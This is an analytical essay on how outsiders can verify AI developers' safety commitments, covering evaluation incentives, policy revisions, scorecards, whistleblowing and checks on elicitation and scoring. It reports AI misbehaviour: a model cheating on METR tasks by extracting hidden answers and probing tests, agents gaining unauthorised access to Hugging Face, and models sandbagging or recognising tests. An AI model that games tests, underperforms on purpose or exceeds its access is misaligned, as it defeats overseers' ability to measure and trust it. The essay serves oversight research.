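However, the rewriting has removed the only word that covered unforeseen dangers. If a model turns out to be good at something harmful that no listed test measures, the developer can release it without breaking the commitment. The developer can also train the model to refuse or fail the listed tasks, or spend its 1% on thousands of low-effort attempts. A weak outside tester could fill the required 200 hours. A verifier would again have to judge the quality of the testing to catch any of this.

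Anthropic's policy has moved in the other direction, from numbers to judgement. Its first version included a rule about using 1% of compute for elicitation, and a requirement to detect a dangerous ability while the model was still a factor of six short of it. In October 2024 Anthropic replaced both with general requirements, such as matching a likely attacker's effort. It explained that specific methods can become outdated as research advances, and that tests fixed in advance may miss new risks or be too cautious. These are good reasons, and they apply to any treaty that names its tests. But an outsider could have checked the 1% rule from computing records, whereas checking the new wording requires judging what likely attackers would do.

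### Meeting the list and missing its purpose

Bengt Holmström and Paul Milgrom analysed the underlying problem in a 1991 paper on employment contracts, *Multitask Principal–Agent Analyses*. In their model, an employee divides effort between tasks, and the employer can measure the results of some tasks better than others. Suppose an extra hour earns the employee α₁ on one task and α₂ on another, and all hours are equally tiring. The employee will do both tasks only if α₁ = α₂. If the employer can't measure the second task at all, α₂ is zero, and any bonus for the first task draws all the effort there. Teachers paid by test scores, for example, have a reason to neglect the curiosity and creative thinking that the tests don't capture. If the employer needs both tasks, a fixed wage may be best, provided the employee is willing to do some work without a bonus.

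A safety agreement creates similar incentives. A developer avoids a penalty by completing the list, but it gains nothing under the agreement by searching for dangers that aren't on the list, and whatever it finds may delay its product. The theory predicts the direction of this incentive but not its strength, because a developer must also consider its reputation and legal liability.

Anthropic's experience checking its own compliance offers some evidence that a fixed schedule can pull effort away from thorough testing. In its first year under the policy, the company had to repeat its evaluations every three months. In October 2024, it disclosed that it had finished the latest round three days late and that its testers had used the extra time to improve their elicitation. It also disclosed that some evaluations had lacked basic techniques, such as letting the model reason step by step or taking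 the best of several attempts. The company judged that it was unlikely to have substantially underestimated its models. It then lengthened the interval to six months because it had concluded that the three-month schedule put frequent testing ahead of thorough testing. An outside verifier who checked only the dates would have caught the delay but missed the weak elicitation, which could have hidden a danger.

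Holmström and Milgrom's fixed wage would correspond to an agreement with no penalty for failing the listed tests, which rivals are unlikely to accept. Other remedies from their analysis would work better here. An employer can measure the neglected task, even roughly, and a verifier can do the same by adding a few unannounced tests that aren't on the list. An employer can also assign hard-to-measure work to separate staff, so that the bonus for measurable work doesn't draw them away from it. In an AI company, the staff who look for unfamiliar dangers could have pay and promotion that don't depend on the audit or the release date.

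### Rules on models, data and code

Baker and colleagues restate many process rules about what staff do as rules about things a verifier can examine, namely the properties of the models, data and code that a developer creates or uses. Data here means training data, user inputs and model outputs. The left and middle columns below summarise some of their examples. The right column lists what each restated rule still leaves to judgement.

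| Process rule | Restated as a rule on models, data and code | Still open to judgement |
|---|---|---|
| Test frontier models regularly for security risks | Test models and their outputs for dangerous abilities and tendencies, at set intervals of training compute or benchmark performance | Which tests to use, and how much effort to put into them |
| Reduce risks in large-scale use | Filter certain inputs and run checks on outputs, in proportion to the risks | What is proportionate |
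| Reduce risks during development | Set requirements for the model's architecture, training data and code | Which requirements reduce the risk |
| Halt work on a model with unmanageable risks | Create no higher-performing successor, and no new outputs from the risky model | When the risks become unmanageable |

A commitment to halt work benefits most from being written so that it can be checked. A company can claim to have stopped while a team quietly continues, but large-scale work would produce a new model or new outputs, and both require computing power that the verifier is already trying to account for.

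Whatever the rule, the verifier must first establish which models, data and code the developer used, so the parties can adopt better tests later without rebuilding the rest of the verification system.

Restating commitments this way has considerable limits, which Baker and colleagues acknowledge. Their methods don't necessarily cover a company's general cybersecurity or ownership structure, although interviews and whistleblowers could reveal, for example, whether most employees work under the security practices the company claims to have. Safety culture isn't among their examples, and it is hard to see how anyone could express it as a property of a file. Of the four families of process commitment, evaluations and safeguards can be restated reasonably well, security poorly, and culture hardly at all.

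They also exclude small-scale computing. A verifier might confirm that 90% of a frontier model's training data follows a rule, but not necessarily 100%, because a developer could process the last few per cent on hardware too small to monitor. This matters for process rules because a small amount of further training can change how a model behaves. Finally, they don't address how to write good rules. Even if a verifier could prove that a model scores below some level on a test, someone would still have to show that the score corresponds to the danger the parties fear. Baker and colleagues note that existing tests of risks and safeguards are limited, and that even perfect tests would be useless to a verifier who didn't know that a hidden model existed.

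### When signatories can rewrite the standard

All of this assumes that the text stays the same, but a company can amend its own voluntary framework. On 24 February 2026, Anthropic replaced its policy with version 3.0 and dropped its best-known commitment. *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, by Williams and Freund of the governance research organisation GovAI, describes this as a promise to pause development and deployment if the company couldn't put adequate protections in place before its models reached the next level of capability. The paper adds that the pledge was never as firm as many people believed. The first version of the policy allowed an exception in an extreme emergency. The second broadened this to let Anthropic lower its protections if a competitor was about to reach the same threshold without equivalent protections.

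Version 3.0 separates what Anthropic will do regardless of others from what it recommends for the whole industry, with the more demanding protections among the recommendations. Anthropic argues that if one developer paused while others carried on, those with the weakest protections would set the pace and the careful developer would lose its ability to do safety research. It adds that the capability thresholds had turned out to be far more ambiguous than expected, that governments had moved slowly, and that one company might find the protections for the highest levels impossible to achieve alone. Williams and Freund report another justification, that the old policy gave the company an incentive not to declare that a model had crossed a threshold, because doing so could force a costly pause.

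That last argument applies to any agreement in which signatories judge whether they have crossed their own thresholds. The more serious the consequences of finding that a threshold has been crossed, the less a rival can rely on the signatory to make that finding.

Critics saw the change as a retreat. Futurism compared Anthropic's path to that of OpenAI, which it accused of abandoning its founding principles, and quoted Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, as telling TIME that stopping training wouldn't have helped anyone. According to Slashdot's *Anthropic Drops Flagship Safety Pledge* (2026), Chris Painter of METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, told TIME that Anthropic was moving into "triage mode" because methods for assessing and reducing risk weren't keeping up with capabilities. Williams and Freund worried that Anthropic had become more likely to deploy models with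 unacceptable risks, and that other developers would use the change as an excuse to weaken their own commitments. Still, they came to prefer an honest statement of limits to a promise that Anthropic would probably have broken, and stressed that the company did not lower any existing protections.

Anthropic still promises to delay in some circumstances. One is when it clearly leads, with a highly capable model that no competitor will soon match. Another is when every competitor with a highly capable model can make a strong case that it has contained the catastrophic risks. Anthropic will then delay until it does at least as well. It admits that it will often lack the information to tell whether these conditions hold. If a promise depends on rivals' safety work, somebody has to verify that work, so the difficulty of checking process standards also weakens the promises companies are willing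 to make.

The new policy relies more on public goals than on binding commitments, and some of these goals are quite specific. One was to build, by 1 January 2027, an internal method for finding jailbreaks (ways round a model's safeguards) that would match or exceed everything found through the company's bug bounty, which pays outsiders for such discoveries. Anthropic's *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates* (2026) reports that the company met this goal in October 2026, after comparing its automated system with bounties it had run between April and September. Williams and Freund describe the company's self-reporting in general as "grading its own homework". This goal specified what to build, a deadline and a standard of comparison, but Anthropic made the comparison and announced the result itself.

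The February change didn't break Anthropic's rules. Under version 3.0, the board approves amendments after consulting the trust, and the company publishes them by the day they take effect. A reviewer who checks only whether Anthropic followed its policy would find no fault with an amendment made this way, however much it weakened the policy. By July 2026, when the policy was at version 3.4, Anthropic had given the trust more power over outside reviews but reduced the number of employees guaranteed to see a fully unredacted Risk Report. In May 2025, the same month it put its security standard into effect, the company had excluded more kinds of insider from the threats the standard had to withstand. Anthropic argued that the few employees capable of stealing a model didn't significantly affect the risks in question. It may be right, but a verifier who had prepared to check the old standard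 would have had to start again.

Compute caps need revising as well. Scholefield and colleagues found some proposals to review compute thresholds once a year and others to review them every couple of months. But revising a cap changes only one number, and every party can immediately see whether it has gone up or down. A change to a process standard may run to several pages, and experts may disagree about whether it makes the standard stricter.

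An agreement between rivals can limit the problem by preventing any one signatory from changing the text alone. It could require the other parties' consent for amendments, and keep a model already in training under the version in force when training began. Mistakes would then take longer to correct. Under such terms, Anthropic would have needed its competitors' consent to abandon a three-month testing schedule that was making its tests worse.

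## What outsiders can learn without access

Anyone can catch a company weakening its published policy by comparing the old and new versions. A verifier without inside access can also read the company's reports on its models, test its products, follow its dealings with regulators and courts, and listen to people who have worked there. Most of these sources can show that something exists or happened, but only a few reveal anything about the quality of the work.

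| Source | What it can establish | What it can't establish | How it can mislead |
|---|---|---|---|
| Safety frameworks | What the company has promised, and when it changed the wording | Whether staff follow the promises | Detailed writing can pass for careful practice |
| System cards (reports that developers publish about a model) | Which tests the developer reports, and the results | Whether the testers tried hard enough | The developer chooses what to include |
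| Tests of public products | That a safeguard fails, if a tester gets past it | What the model can do without safeguards; anything about unreleased models | The company can change the product after the test |
| Incident disclosures | That an incident happened | How many incidents nobody noticed or reported | A company with better monitoring has more to report |
| Reports required by law | What the company told the authorities | Whether the underlying work was good | Readers may take a filed report for one that officials have checked |
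| Court filings | What staff wrote at the time, if the documents become public | Anything about conduct that nobody sues over | Each side picks the documents that help its case |
| Departing staff | How the company looked to someone inside | Usually, whether a specific breach took place | People who leave contented rarely explain themselves in public |
| Whistleblowers | A specific breach, sometimes including poor work | That there was no breach, if nobody comes forward | The person may be mistaken, aggrieved or aware of only part of the story |

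### Documents that companies write about themselves

Outsiders can most easily check a promise to publish something, because they don't need to visit the company to see whether it did. Companies at the AI Seoul Summit committed to publish their safety frameworks. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025), a study by the non-profit SaferAI, found that twelve companies had done so and that six others, including Mistral AI and Zhipu AI, had not.

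Outsiders can also compare documents with each other and with events. Elon Musk's xAI promised in its framework to share evaluation results, then released its Grok 4 model without a model card (also called a system card). An early draft of the framework set specific capability thresholds, which xAI removed from the final version. Stelling and colleagues note that Grok 4, released a month before that final version, exceeded the draft's thresholds for cyberattack skills. Reviewers for the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026), a twice-yearly assessment by a non-profit that campaigns on AI risk, made similar comparisons and concluded that OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta, like Anthropic, had weakened or dropped their pledges to pause.

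System cards contain more evidence about actual work, since they give test results for a particular model. But the reader has to trust that the developer ran the tests as described and put real effort into them. Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026*, an annual survey of the field, warns that leading developers are disclosing less and that independent tests don't always confirm what they report.

Laws add a penalty for breaking or misreporting a commitment. Under California's SB 53, a large developer that violates its own framework faces a fine of up to $1 million per violation, though Stelling and colleagues point out that the law doesn't make clear what counts as a violation. The maximum fine is less than 0.2% of annual revenue for any developer above the law's $500 million revenue threshold. Developers also report critical safety incidents to California's Office of Emergency Services, which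 is only required to publish anonymised summaries. In Europe, companies that sign the code of practice for the EU AI Act give their frameworks to the EU's AI Office, which doesn't have to pass them on. A regulator may therefore learn a good deal, while a competitor deciding whether to hold back its own model may learn almost nothing.

### Tests of public products

Anyone with an account can test a released model, and the results don't depend on the developer's honesty. One successful attempt to get dangerous instructions out of a model proves that its safeguards can fail, but many failed attempts are much weaker evidence that the safeguards work. If 300 independent attempts all fail, a verifier can be 95% confident only that the success rate is below about 1% per attempt. At a rate of 1%, someone who tried 500 times would have a 99% chance of succeeding at least once. The 1% limit also applies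 only to attacks similar to the ones the verifier tried.

Testing the public version of a model can't measure its full ability, because the safeguards block some requests. If the model refuses to help with a cyberattack, the tester can't tell whether it could have helped. The developer can test the model without the safeguards, as can outsiders who are given special access.

The public also cannot test an unreleased model. In September 2026, OpenAI cancelled the release of GPT-6.1 Astra. According to The Straits Times' *OpenAI says three employees fired for mishandling ‘sensitive’ info*, the company had found that the model was unreliable and often ignored instructions. Outsiders who tested only public products could not have discovered this, even though a model that ignores instructions can also do damage on a company's internal systems.

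Outside testers face some legal risk. *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* (Wang, Huang and colleagues, 2025) cites research which found that companies' rules for outside researchers are unclear and uneven. Someone who tests a model in good faith may worry about legal action unless the company has promised not to take any. A company could therefore have a clean public record partly because it discourages outside testing.

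### Incidents and lawsuits

Outsiders may learn about a failure from its victims. After the summer's incidents with AI agents, OpenAI notified more than 100 organisations about unauthorised access connected with its systems, according to Geo News' *OpenAI firings* (2026). The company added that a notification doesn't always mean that anyone accessed confidential information. The number is hard to interpret because a developer that searches its logs thoroughly will find more incidents than one that doesn't. A rival that notified only five organisations could have safer agents or poorer monitoring.

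Lawsuits can reveal more, because a court can order a company to hand over documents it never meant to publish. Families have sued OpenAI and Google over suicides, alleging that chatbots encouraged or affirmed self-harm, and California has sued OpenAI. But the claims in a complaint are unproven, and the supporting documents may take years to appear or stay sealed after a settlement. Lawsuits also tend to follow harm, whereas many safety commitments exist to prevent harms that haven't happened yet.

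### Scorecards built on public evidence

Several groups have used public evidence to score companies. Wang and colleagues graded the 16 companies that had signed the 2023 White House commitments. They divided the eight commitments into 30 yes-or-no indicators, such as whether the company carries out internal red-teaming. A company scored 1 on an indicator if documents it had published by the end of 2024 contained enough evidence, and 0 otherwise. The average score was 53%, with OpenAI highest at 83% and Apple lowest at 13%.

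Two researchers separately scored all 480 combinations of company and indicator and agreed on 76% of them. The whole team then settled the rest. Two people scoring by coin toss would agree on about half. The researchers worked from specific criteria and public documents, and attributed much of the disagreement to the vague wording of the commitments. Parties to a treaty would probably disagree more often because they would have a stake in the answer.

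The averages differ greatly between commitments:

| Commitment | Average score |
|---|---|
| Mark AI-generated audio and images | 92% |
| Report publicly on models' abilities and limits | 64% |
| Test models by red-teaming | 35% |
| Reward outsiders who report flaws | 34% |
| Protect model weights | 17% or 23% |

The two figures for model weights differ because Palantir, a data-analysis company, has full marks in the detailed table but counts as a zero in the abstract. With either figure, this is the lowest score for any of the eight commitments, and at least ten of the 16 companies scored zero.

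Most companies may be protecting their weights without disclosing how. They promised the White House that they would invest in cybersecurity and in safeguards against insider threats, but not that they would publish the details, which could help an attacker. Some of the 16 also develop few models of their own, so the commitment hardly applies to them. The score for marking AI-generated content is too high because companies that make no audio or images got full marks. The eight that do make them averaged 84%.

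A verifier can infer less from a company's silence when compliant companies often stay silent too. Suppose half of all companies protect their weights well, and 80% of those publish nothing about it, compared with 95% of the rest. A verifier who finds nothing should still put the chance of good protection at about 46%. If half of all companies measured their models' abilities and only 5% of those withheld the results, because customers want to see them, silence would lower the chance that a company had measured them from 50% to about 5%. All 16 companies reported their models' abilities, which Wang and colleagues attribute to market forces. Outsiders can therefore learn most about what companies would want to publish anyway.

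A score of 1 can also mislead. Meta got the point for protecting children because it works with child-safety organisations, even though the encryption on its platforms prevents anyone from detecting some forms of abuse. The researchers gave credit for constructive steps even when a company's other conduct seemed to contradict them.

The Future of Life Institute relies more on expert judgement. For its July 2026 edition, it collected public evidence on nine companies and sent them a questionnaire. Seven outside experts then graded the companies from A to F in areas such as risk assessment and governance. Each expert decided how much weight to give each of the 37 indicators. Anthropic came first with a C+, followed by OpenAI and Google DeepMind with a C each. Meta received a D+, Z.ai and Alibaba Cloud a D-, and xAI, DeepSeek and Mistral failed.

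The three leading companies each got their best grade for sharing information. The five companies that answered the questionnaire took the top five places overall. Companies with good practices may be more willing to answer. But the index counts answering as one of its indicators, and the answers give reviewers evidence they can't get elsewhere. For the first time, xAI didn't answer, and its grade fell from a D to an F. The missing answers may have contributed, though reviewers also found no evidence that xAI had a meaningful safety team.

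The institute acknowledges that it can't easily distinguish poor transparency from poor practice, that it has to assume companies' official reports are truthful, and that its method may undervalue things like safety culture. It doesn't grade how well companies protect their model weights, because they rarely disclose this information.

SaferAI examines only the frameworks. Stelling and colleagues scored the twelve published frameworks against 65 criteria adapted from industries such as aviation and nuclear power. Scores ranged from 8% for Cohere to 34% for Anthropic, with a median of 18%. A company that adopted the best existing provision on every criterion would have scored 54%. SaferAI has since updated its ratings, most recently in July 2026, after several companies had revised their frameworks.

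These scores measure what a company has written down. A company with strong internal practices and a brief document would score badly, while one with a detailed document that its staff ignore would score well. The researchers see no way for outsiders to tell the two apart without independent audits. The scores also reflect whether a process is present, not how good it is, so a company could earn credit for setting a danger threshold that is far too high, or for promising an audit and then hiring an incompetent auditor.

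Scorecards that measure different things can therefore produce different rankings. SaferAI put Meta slightly ahead of Google DeepMind, by 21% to 20%, because Meta's framework had more explicit commitments on some points. Another tracker, AI Lab Watch, which also considers factors such as safety research, gave Meta 5% and Google DeepMind 20%. A rival could cite one scorecard to claim that Meta was falling short, or the other to claim that it was doing fine.

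### Departing staff and whistleblowers

Former employees can describe things that their company would never publish. Jacob Coxon, a researcher who resigned from Anthropic in September 2026, accused the leading developers of "gaming with our lives" in their race to build more powerful models. Later that month David Robinson, a senior figure in OpenAI's safety systems team, left and wrote in *The Atlantic* that the company's "unimpeded optimism" had made things dangerous. But these warnings concern the direction of a company or an industry, and a verifier would need something more specific to find a breach. Some former staff can't say even that much. The Future of Life Institute criticises Meta for actively enforcing a non-disparagement agreement.

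A whistleblower can supply the missing details, but somebody who knows about the breach has to be willing to report it. If each of n people who know would report it with probability p, and they decide independently, the chance that at least one does is

1 − (1 − p)ⁿ

Suppose each person who knows about a breach has a 2% chance of exposing it, independently of the others. A breach known to 5 people then comes to light about 10% of the time, one known to 50 people 64% of the time, and one known to 150 people 95% of the time. Exposure becomes more likely than not at 35 people. The 2% is a guess, and real decisions aren't independent, since colleagues influence each other and fear the same managers, but the number of people who know still matters a great deal.

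More people usually know about a secret training run than about a careless test. Installing and running 32,000 undeclared chips would involve builders, electricians, suppliers and engineers, many of whom would notice something odd. Perhaps five people know how much effort went into a particular evaluation, and they may sincerely believe it was enough. Even so, whistleblowers are among the few sources that can tell outsiders anything about the quality of an evaluation. For example, the public learned about internal emails on rushed security testing at OpenAI from the *New York Times*, not from any system card.

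Legal protection raises p, but the existing protection is narrow. SB 53 forbids developers to retaliate against employees whose job involves assessing or managing the risk of critical safety incidents. These employees can report a violation of the act, or a specific and substantial danger to the public from a catastrophic risk, to the state attorney general, a federal authority, or someone inside the company with the power to act on it. Large developers must also run an anonymous internal channel for such reports. Employees in other roles have to rely on California's general whistleblower law, which covers reports of illegal conduct. The EU's AI Act extends the existing whistleblower directive to people who report breaches of the act. They can go straight to the authorities, but the directive protects them for going to the press only in limited circumstances.

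Breaking a voluntary agreement isn't usually illegal, so an employee who reports that a company has ignored the White House Accord may have no protection. Companies could fix this by copying their Accord commitment into the framework they publish under SB 53. Breaking it would then violate the law, and the safety staff who reported the violation would have protection.

Internal whistleblowing policies matter too, because most concerns never leave the company. The Future of Life Institute asks companies more questions about whistleblowing than about any other subject. It grades how open and how good each policy is, and how the company has treated people who spoke up. It found no clear whistleblowing channel at Z.ai. Meta's written policy scored reasonably well, but the reviewers thought the company's suppression of dissent undermined it. This is another case where a good written policy is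 weak evidence of good practice.

### The OpenAI dismissals

Staff who deal with outside evaluators can be in an uncertain position, as a dispute at OpenAI shows. On 1 October 2026, two days after signing the White House Accord, the company confirmed that it had dismissed three researchers for mishandling sensitive information. The *Wall Street Journal* named them as Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni, who all worked on safety or alignment, and reported that OpenAI accused them of sharing confidential information with an outside AI safety organisation.

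Korbak identified the organisation as METR, the non-profit evaluator. After OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face in July, OpenAI let METR staff and an employee of the safety organisation Redwood Research work in its offices for six days to study how its models had behaved. According to Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Fires Three Safety Researchers Over Alleged Leak Of Confidential Data*, Korbak had said publicly that he was OpenAI's technical contact for that investigation. The Associated Press' *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (2026) reports his claim that OpenAI told him it was dismissing him for how he communicated with METR, without giving more detail. He replied that talking to METR was his job.

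The three researchers set out their side in an open letter to OpenAI's board members and safety committees. In it, they describe Balesni's work with other companies on keeping AI models open to monitoring, and say he took care to remove sensitive details from material before sharing it. Balesni wrote separately that he believed the company had fired all three for putting safety ahead of its near-term interests. The researchers also feared that OpenAI's communication about the dismissals was discouraging others from speaking openly about safety.

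OpenAI rejects this account. In a statement on 9 October, reproduced in Financial Express' *OpenAI defends firing three safety researchers after ‘significant breach of trust’*, its research leaders said the dismissals "were not about raising safety concerns or speaking out". They said the investigation had found a significant breach of trust beyond what the letter described, but didn't explain it, saying that OpenAI generally keeps employment matters private. They also promised to go ahead with embedding outside assessors. The blogger thezvi, in *OpenAI Fires Three Safety Researchers*, points out that OpenAI didn't make clear whether it had told the three about the further breach.

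The public evidence isn't enough to show who is right. All three had openly criticised the industry or OpenAI for weeks, and in September Korbak wrote that he was very happy to be allowed to do so. That fits OpenAI's claim that it tolerates dissent. But a company that wanted to remove critics could find a breach of its rules on sensitive information more easily than most other grounds, especially against someone whose work involved sharing information with outsiders. To decide, a verifier would need the messages, the policy and a record of how OpenAI had treated other staff who broke it.

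The dismissals could weaken whistleblowing even if OpenAI was justified, since employees can't judge the case any better than the public can. If the dismissals cut the chance that any one employee would report a breach from 2% to 0.5%, the chance of exposing a breach known to 50 people would fall from 64% to 22%.

Existing law gives staff in Korbak's position little reassurance. SB 53 protects reports to the authorities and to certain people inside the company, and METR is neither. The auditors that companies agreed to hire under the accord wouldn't automatically qualify either, unless the company had given them authority to investigate internally. An employee who wants to tell an auditor about a weak evaluation therefore depends on the company's permission, and should probably get it in writing.

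## How to check that evaluations were done well

If a developer gives a verifier access to the model, the test records and the people who ran the tests, the verifier can make five checks. Their order matters, because careful scoring is useless if the developer tested the wrong model.

| Check | Evidence that can settle it | What experts still have to judge |
|---|---|---|
| Did the developer test the model it uses? | Matching fingerprints of weights and code; reruns on the released model | Whether a small later change matters |
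| Did the tests cover the agreed risks? | A list of tests set against the list of risks | Whether each test measures the danger |
| Did the testers try hard enough? | Logs of tools, budget and attempts; a rerun that scores higher | What a skilled attacker could add |
| Did they score the answers soundly? | Transcripts that a second team can score again | What counts as a success |
| Did the result affect a decision? | Dated records of thresholds, results and decisions | What the company would have done anyway |

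### Which model the testers had

The MIRI report on verification lists establishing that evaluation results are authentic as its third policy goal, after tracking chips and ruling out large training runs. Scher and Thiergart set three conditions for this kind of evaluation: the model tested has to be the one the parties care about, the developer's weights and the evaluator's questions have to stay secret, and the test has to measure what it is supposed to measure. Their proposals mainly address the first two conditions.

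One proposal uses a trusted execution environment, a sealed part of a chip that runs only code both sides have approved. During the test, the chip computes a fingerprint of the model's weights and code and signs it with a secret key. The verifier compares this with a fingerprint of the model that customers or staff are using, and a match shows that the tested model is the one in use. Scher and Thiergart consider the problem nearly solved in theory, at least for basic tests. But when they wrote in 2024, Nvidia's version worked only on single chips, and nobody had tested it enough to trust it against a hostile state. Inspectors who watch the tests in person could do this with less technology, but they would see more of the developer's secrets.

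A fingerprint also changes completely if a single number in the model does, so it can't show how much two models differ. Developers often keep adjusting a model after outsiders have tested it. SecureBio, a non-profit, tested a "representative launch candidate" of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol for abilities relevant to biological misuse, according to its *GPT-5.6 Sol Pre-Release Testing Report*. For the earlier GPT-5.5, SecureBio had access to two pre-release versions for a week in April 2026. If the released model's fingerprint differs from the tested one's, the verifier needs a secure record of every change in between and an expert to judge whether those changes could have added a dangerous ability. Once the model is public, the verifier can also repeat some of the tests on it and compare the scores.

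Suppose a developer gives its model 100 textbook questions about microbes and the model does badly. The fingerprints match, the logs are complete, and a rerun produces the same score. The result is authentic, but the model might still be able to talk a novice through a laboratory procedure, which the questions didn't test. Scher and Thiergart describe secure evaluation as a set of narrow technical problems and effective evaluation as a long-term scientific project.

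### What the tests covered

A verifier can quickly check that every risk named in the agreement has at least one test, but it is much harder to tell whether the tests are relevant. *Third-Party Assessments* (2025), from the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body for leading AI developers, recommends a methodology review, in which experts examine a test's design without running it. They might ask whether a hacking contest measures the ability to attack real systems or only to solve puzzles. They would also look for tests that are too easy to give any warning, or so hard that a model could fail them and still be dangerous.

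These reviews require people who understand both testing and the danger in question, and those people can disagree. They can narrow the disagreement by insisting on a precise definition of what a test measures. *Automated Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026), guidance from the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science agreed by public bodies from nine countries and the European Union, asks evaluators to write this definition before they start and to state what it leaves out. It also suggests giving the same tasks to people, so that the model's score can be compared with theirs.

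Coverage also depends on time. NPR's *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe* reports that SecureBio had agreed on five business days to test OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra before release, got four, and reduced the scope of its assessment. Several evaluators have adopted a standard called AEF-1, which says that an independent evaluation often needs at least 20. A verifier can easily count the days, but it takes a biologist to judge whether the tests SecureBio dropped were important.

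### How hard the testers tried

Weak elicitation is the easiest way to get a reassuring result without lying. Results depend heavily on the harness, the software around a model that gives it tools, keeps track of its work and lets it retry after a mistake. OpenAI's *A shared playbook for trustworthy third party evaluations* (2026) reports that GPT-5.5 did better at long simulated cyberattacks when the harness condensed earlier work so the model didn't lose track of it. Testers who left this feature out would have underestimated the model.

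Results also depend on how many tokens (the small chunks of text that models read and write) a model is allowed to use. OpenAI cites a cyberattack test by the UK's AI Security Institute in which raising the limit from 10 million to 100 million tokens improved performance by up to 59%. Performance was still rising at the highest limit, so the test established only a minimum for the model's ability. OpenAI recommends that evaluators say so when this happens and consider reporting the cost of each success. If a model completes an attack in only 2% of attempts and each attempt costs $50, a successful attack costs $2,500 on average, which many criminals could afford.

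A verifier can read most of this from the logs, including the harness, the budget, the number of attempts and whether the safeguards were off. It should also look at the settings the testers tried and rejected. The International Network recommends keeping these records and separating the questions used to improve the setup from those used for the final score. It suggests starting with 70–80% of the questions for improving the setup and 20–30% for the final score. Without this split, testers can end up with a setup that suits only the questions they practised on, and so overstate what the model can do.

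The strongest check is for the verifier to try harder than the developer did to elicit the model's full capabilities. If the verifier's score is much higher, the developer's elicitation was too weak, and that result is hard to dispute. If the scores are similar, the developer may have found the model's limit, or both teams may have missed the same technique. Scher and Thiergart think it may be impossible to prove sufficient elicitation for very advanced systems, because the proof would have to hold even if the developer or the model were deliberately underperforming.

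### How they scored the answers

Many tests have answers that a computer can check, but a written plan or a long explanation needs a judge, which is often another AI model. The International Network advises evaluators to compare the AI judge's scores with human scores on a sample of answers. A verifier can do the same if the developer has kept the transcripts.

Agreeing on what counts as a success is harder. In June 2026, METR (2026) tried to measure GPT-5.6 Sol's time horizon. METR gives a model software tasks, estimates how long each would take a skilled person, and fits a curve that predicts the model's success rate from task length. The 50% time horizon is the task length at which the curve predicts the model will succeed half the time.

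GPT-5.6 Sol cheated more often than any public model METR had tested with the same harness. METR defines cheating as exploiting a bug in the test or using a forbidden strategy instead of solving the task. In one task, the model extracted hidden source code that described the expected answer. In another, it hid code in its early submissions that revealed the tests it would face. METR calculated the model's time horizon in three ways. The results are shown below, with the verdict each would produce under a hypothetical agreement to withhold any model with a time horizon above 40 hours.

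| Treatment of cheating | Time horizon | 95% confidence interval | Verdict at 40 hours |
|---|---|---|---|
| Count it as failure | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours | Release |
| Leave those attempts out | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours | Withhold |
| Count it as success | Over 270 hours | Beyond the range METR considers reliable | Withhold |

Two honest verifiers with the same transcripts could therefore reach opposite verdicts. METR's standard method counts cheating as failure because the model didn't do the task, but this understates the model's ability if it could have done the task honestly. Counting cheating as success gives credit for work the model didn't do, though a verifier worried about hacking might want to know that the model can find and exploit hidden weaknesses. Leaving the cheating attempts out removed all the data for several of the most informative long tasks. The Decoder's *GPT-5.6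 Sol cheats on software tests more than any model before it* points out that only five of METR's 228 tasks were designed to take 16 hours or more. The resulting shortage of data on long tasks helps explain an interval that reaches 11,400 hours, more than five years of full-time work.

The highest estimate is at least 24 times the lowest, whereas uncertainty about chip utilisation could make the earlier compute estimate wrong by a factor of at most 2.5.

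Drafters could settle the dispute in advance by choosing one rule. If they count cheating as failure, everyone gets 11.3 hours and the developer can release the model. But a model that cheats on tasks it could have solved would then get a lower score and be more likely to stay under the threshold, so the developer would have less reason to fix the cheating. Drafters could instead treat any result that is too uncertain as a breach. The upper end of the interval for 11.3 hours is 40 hours, exactly at the threshold, so the verifiers would then argue about how that figure was rounded.

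METR didn't consider any of the three figures a robust measurement. It concluded from the long-term trend and other scores supplied by OpenAI that the model was not significantly beyond the state of the art in software and research tasks. That may well be right, but it is an expert judgement based partly on the developer's own data. The same problem affected GPT-5.4. OpenAI notes that METR's estimate for that model fell from about 13 hours to about 6 after people reviewed the transcripts and rejected the successes that came from cheating.

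### What the developer did with the result

A good test doesn't make anyone safer if the developer ignores the results. To check whether the developer considered them, a verifier should compare dates. Before seeing any results, the developer should have written down which ones would delay the release, and the people who approved the release should have received the results before deciding. If the launch date was already set when testing began, the verifier should ask whether anyone had the power to change it.

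A passed test is weak evidence that a company acts on its evaluations, because the company would have released the model anyway. Bad results are more informative. OpenAI's tests of GPT-6 Astra combined automated benchmarks with expert assessments, and found a significant increase in cyberattack skills over GPT-5.6 Sol. The company rated the model Critical, the highest level in its risk framework, and before release it explained publicly how it was preparing to release a model with such abilities safely. OpenAI's *Helping build shared standards for advanced AI* reports that tests by the US and UK governments' AI institutes led to "concrete improvements" in its systems. A verifier could check this by comparing the systems before and after the tests.

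An argument that the model is safe enough usually links a test result to a decision. The Frontier Model Forum calls examining this argument a holistic review, and lists errors that reviewers commonly find. Developers may treat a lack of evidence of danger as evidence of safety, choose the data that suit them, or underestimate attackers' capabilities. Reviewers can spot these errors on paper, but the documents describe only how the company intended its safeguards to work. Only the company's staff can say whether it would have made the same decision without the test, and they may not know.

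### Models that recognise a test

All five checks assume that a model behaves the same way in a test as in real use. This is becoming harder to assume because of evaluation awareness, a model's ability to tell the two apart. A model that recognises a test of dangerous abilities could deliberately do badly, which researchers call sandbagging. If it recognises a test of how it tends to behave, it could behave better than usual.

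In September 2025, Apollo Research, which studies deception by AI models, and OpenAI found that OpenAI's o3 model sometimes wrote in its reasoning that it seemed to be in a test, and that this affected how it behaved. *Metagaming matters for training, evaluation, and oversight* (Schoen and Nitishinskaya, 2026) looks for the source of this habit in a stretch of o3's training that came before any safety training and aimed only to improve its abilities. During it, the share of alignment tests in which the model said it was being tested rose from 2% to 20.6%, although its developers hadn't trained it on such tests. The share stayed at zero on tests of ability.

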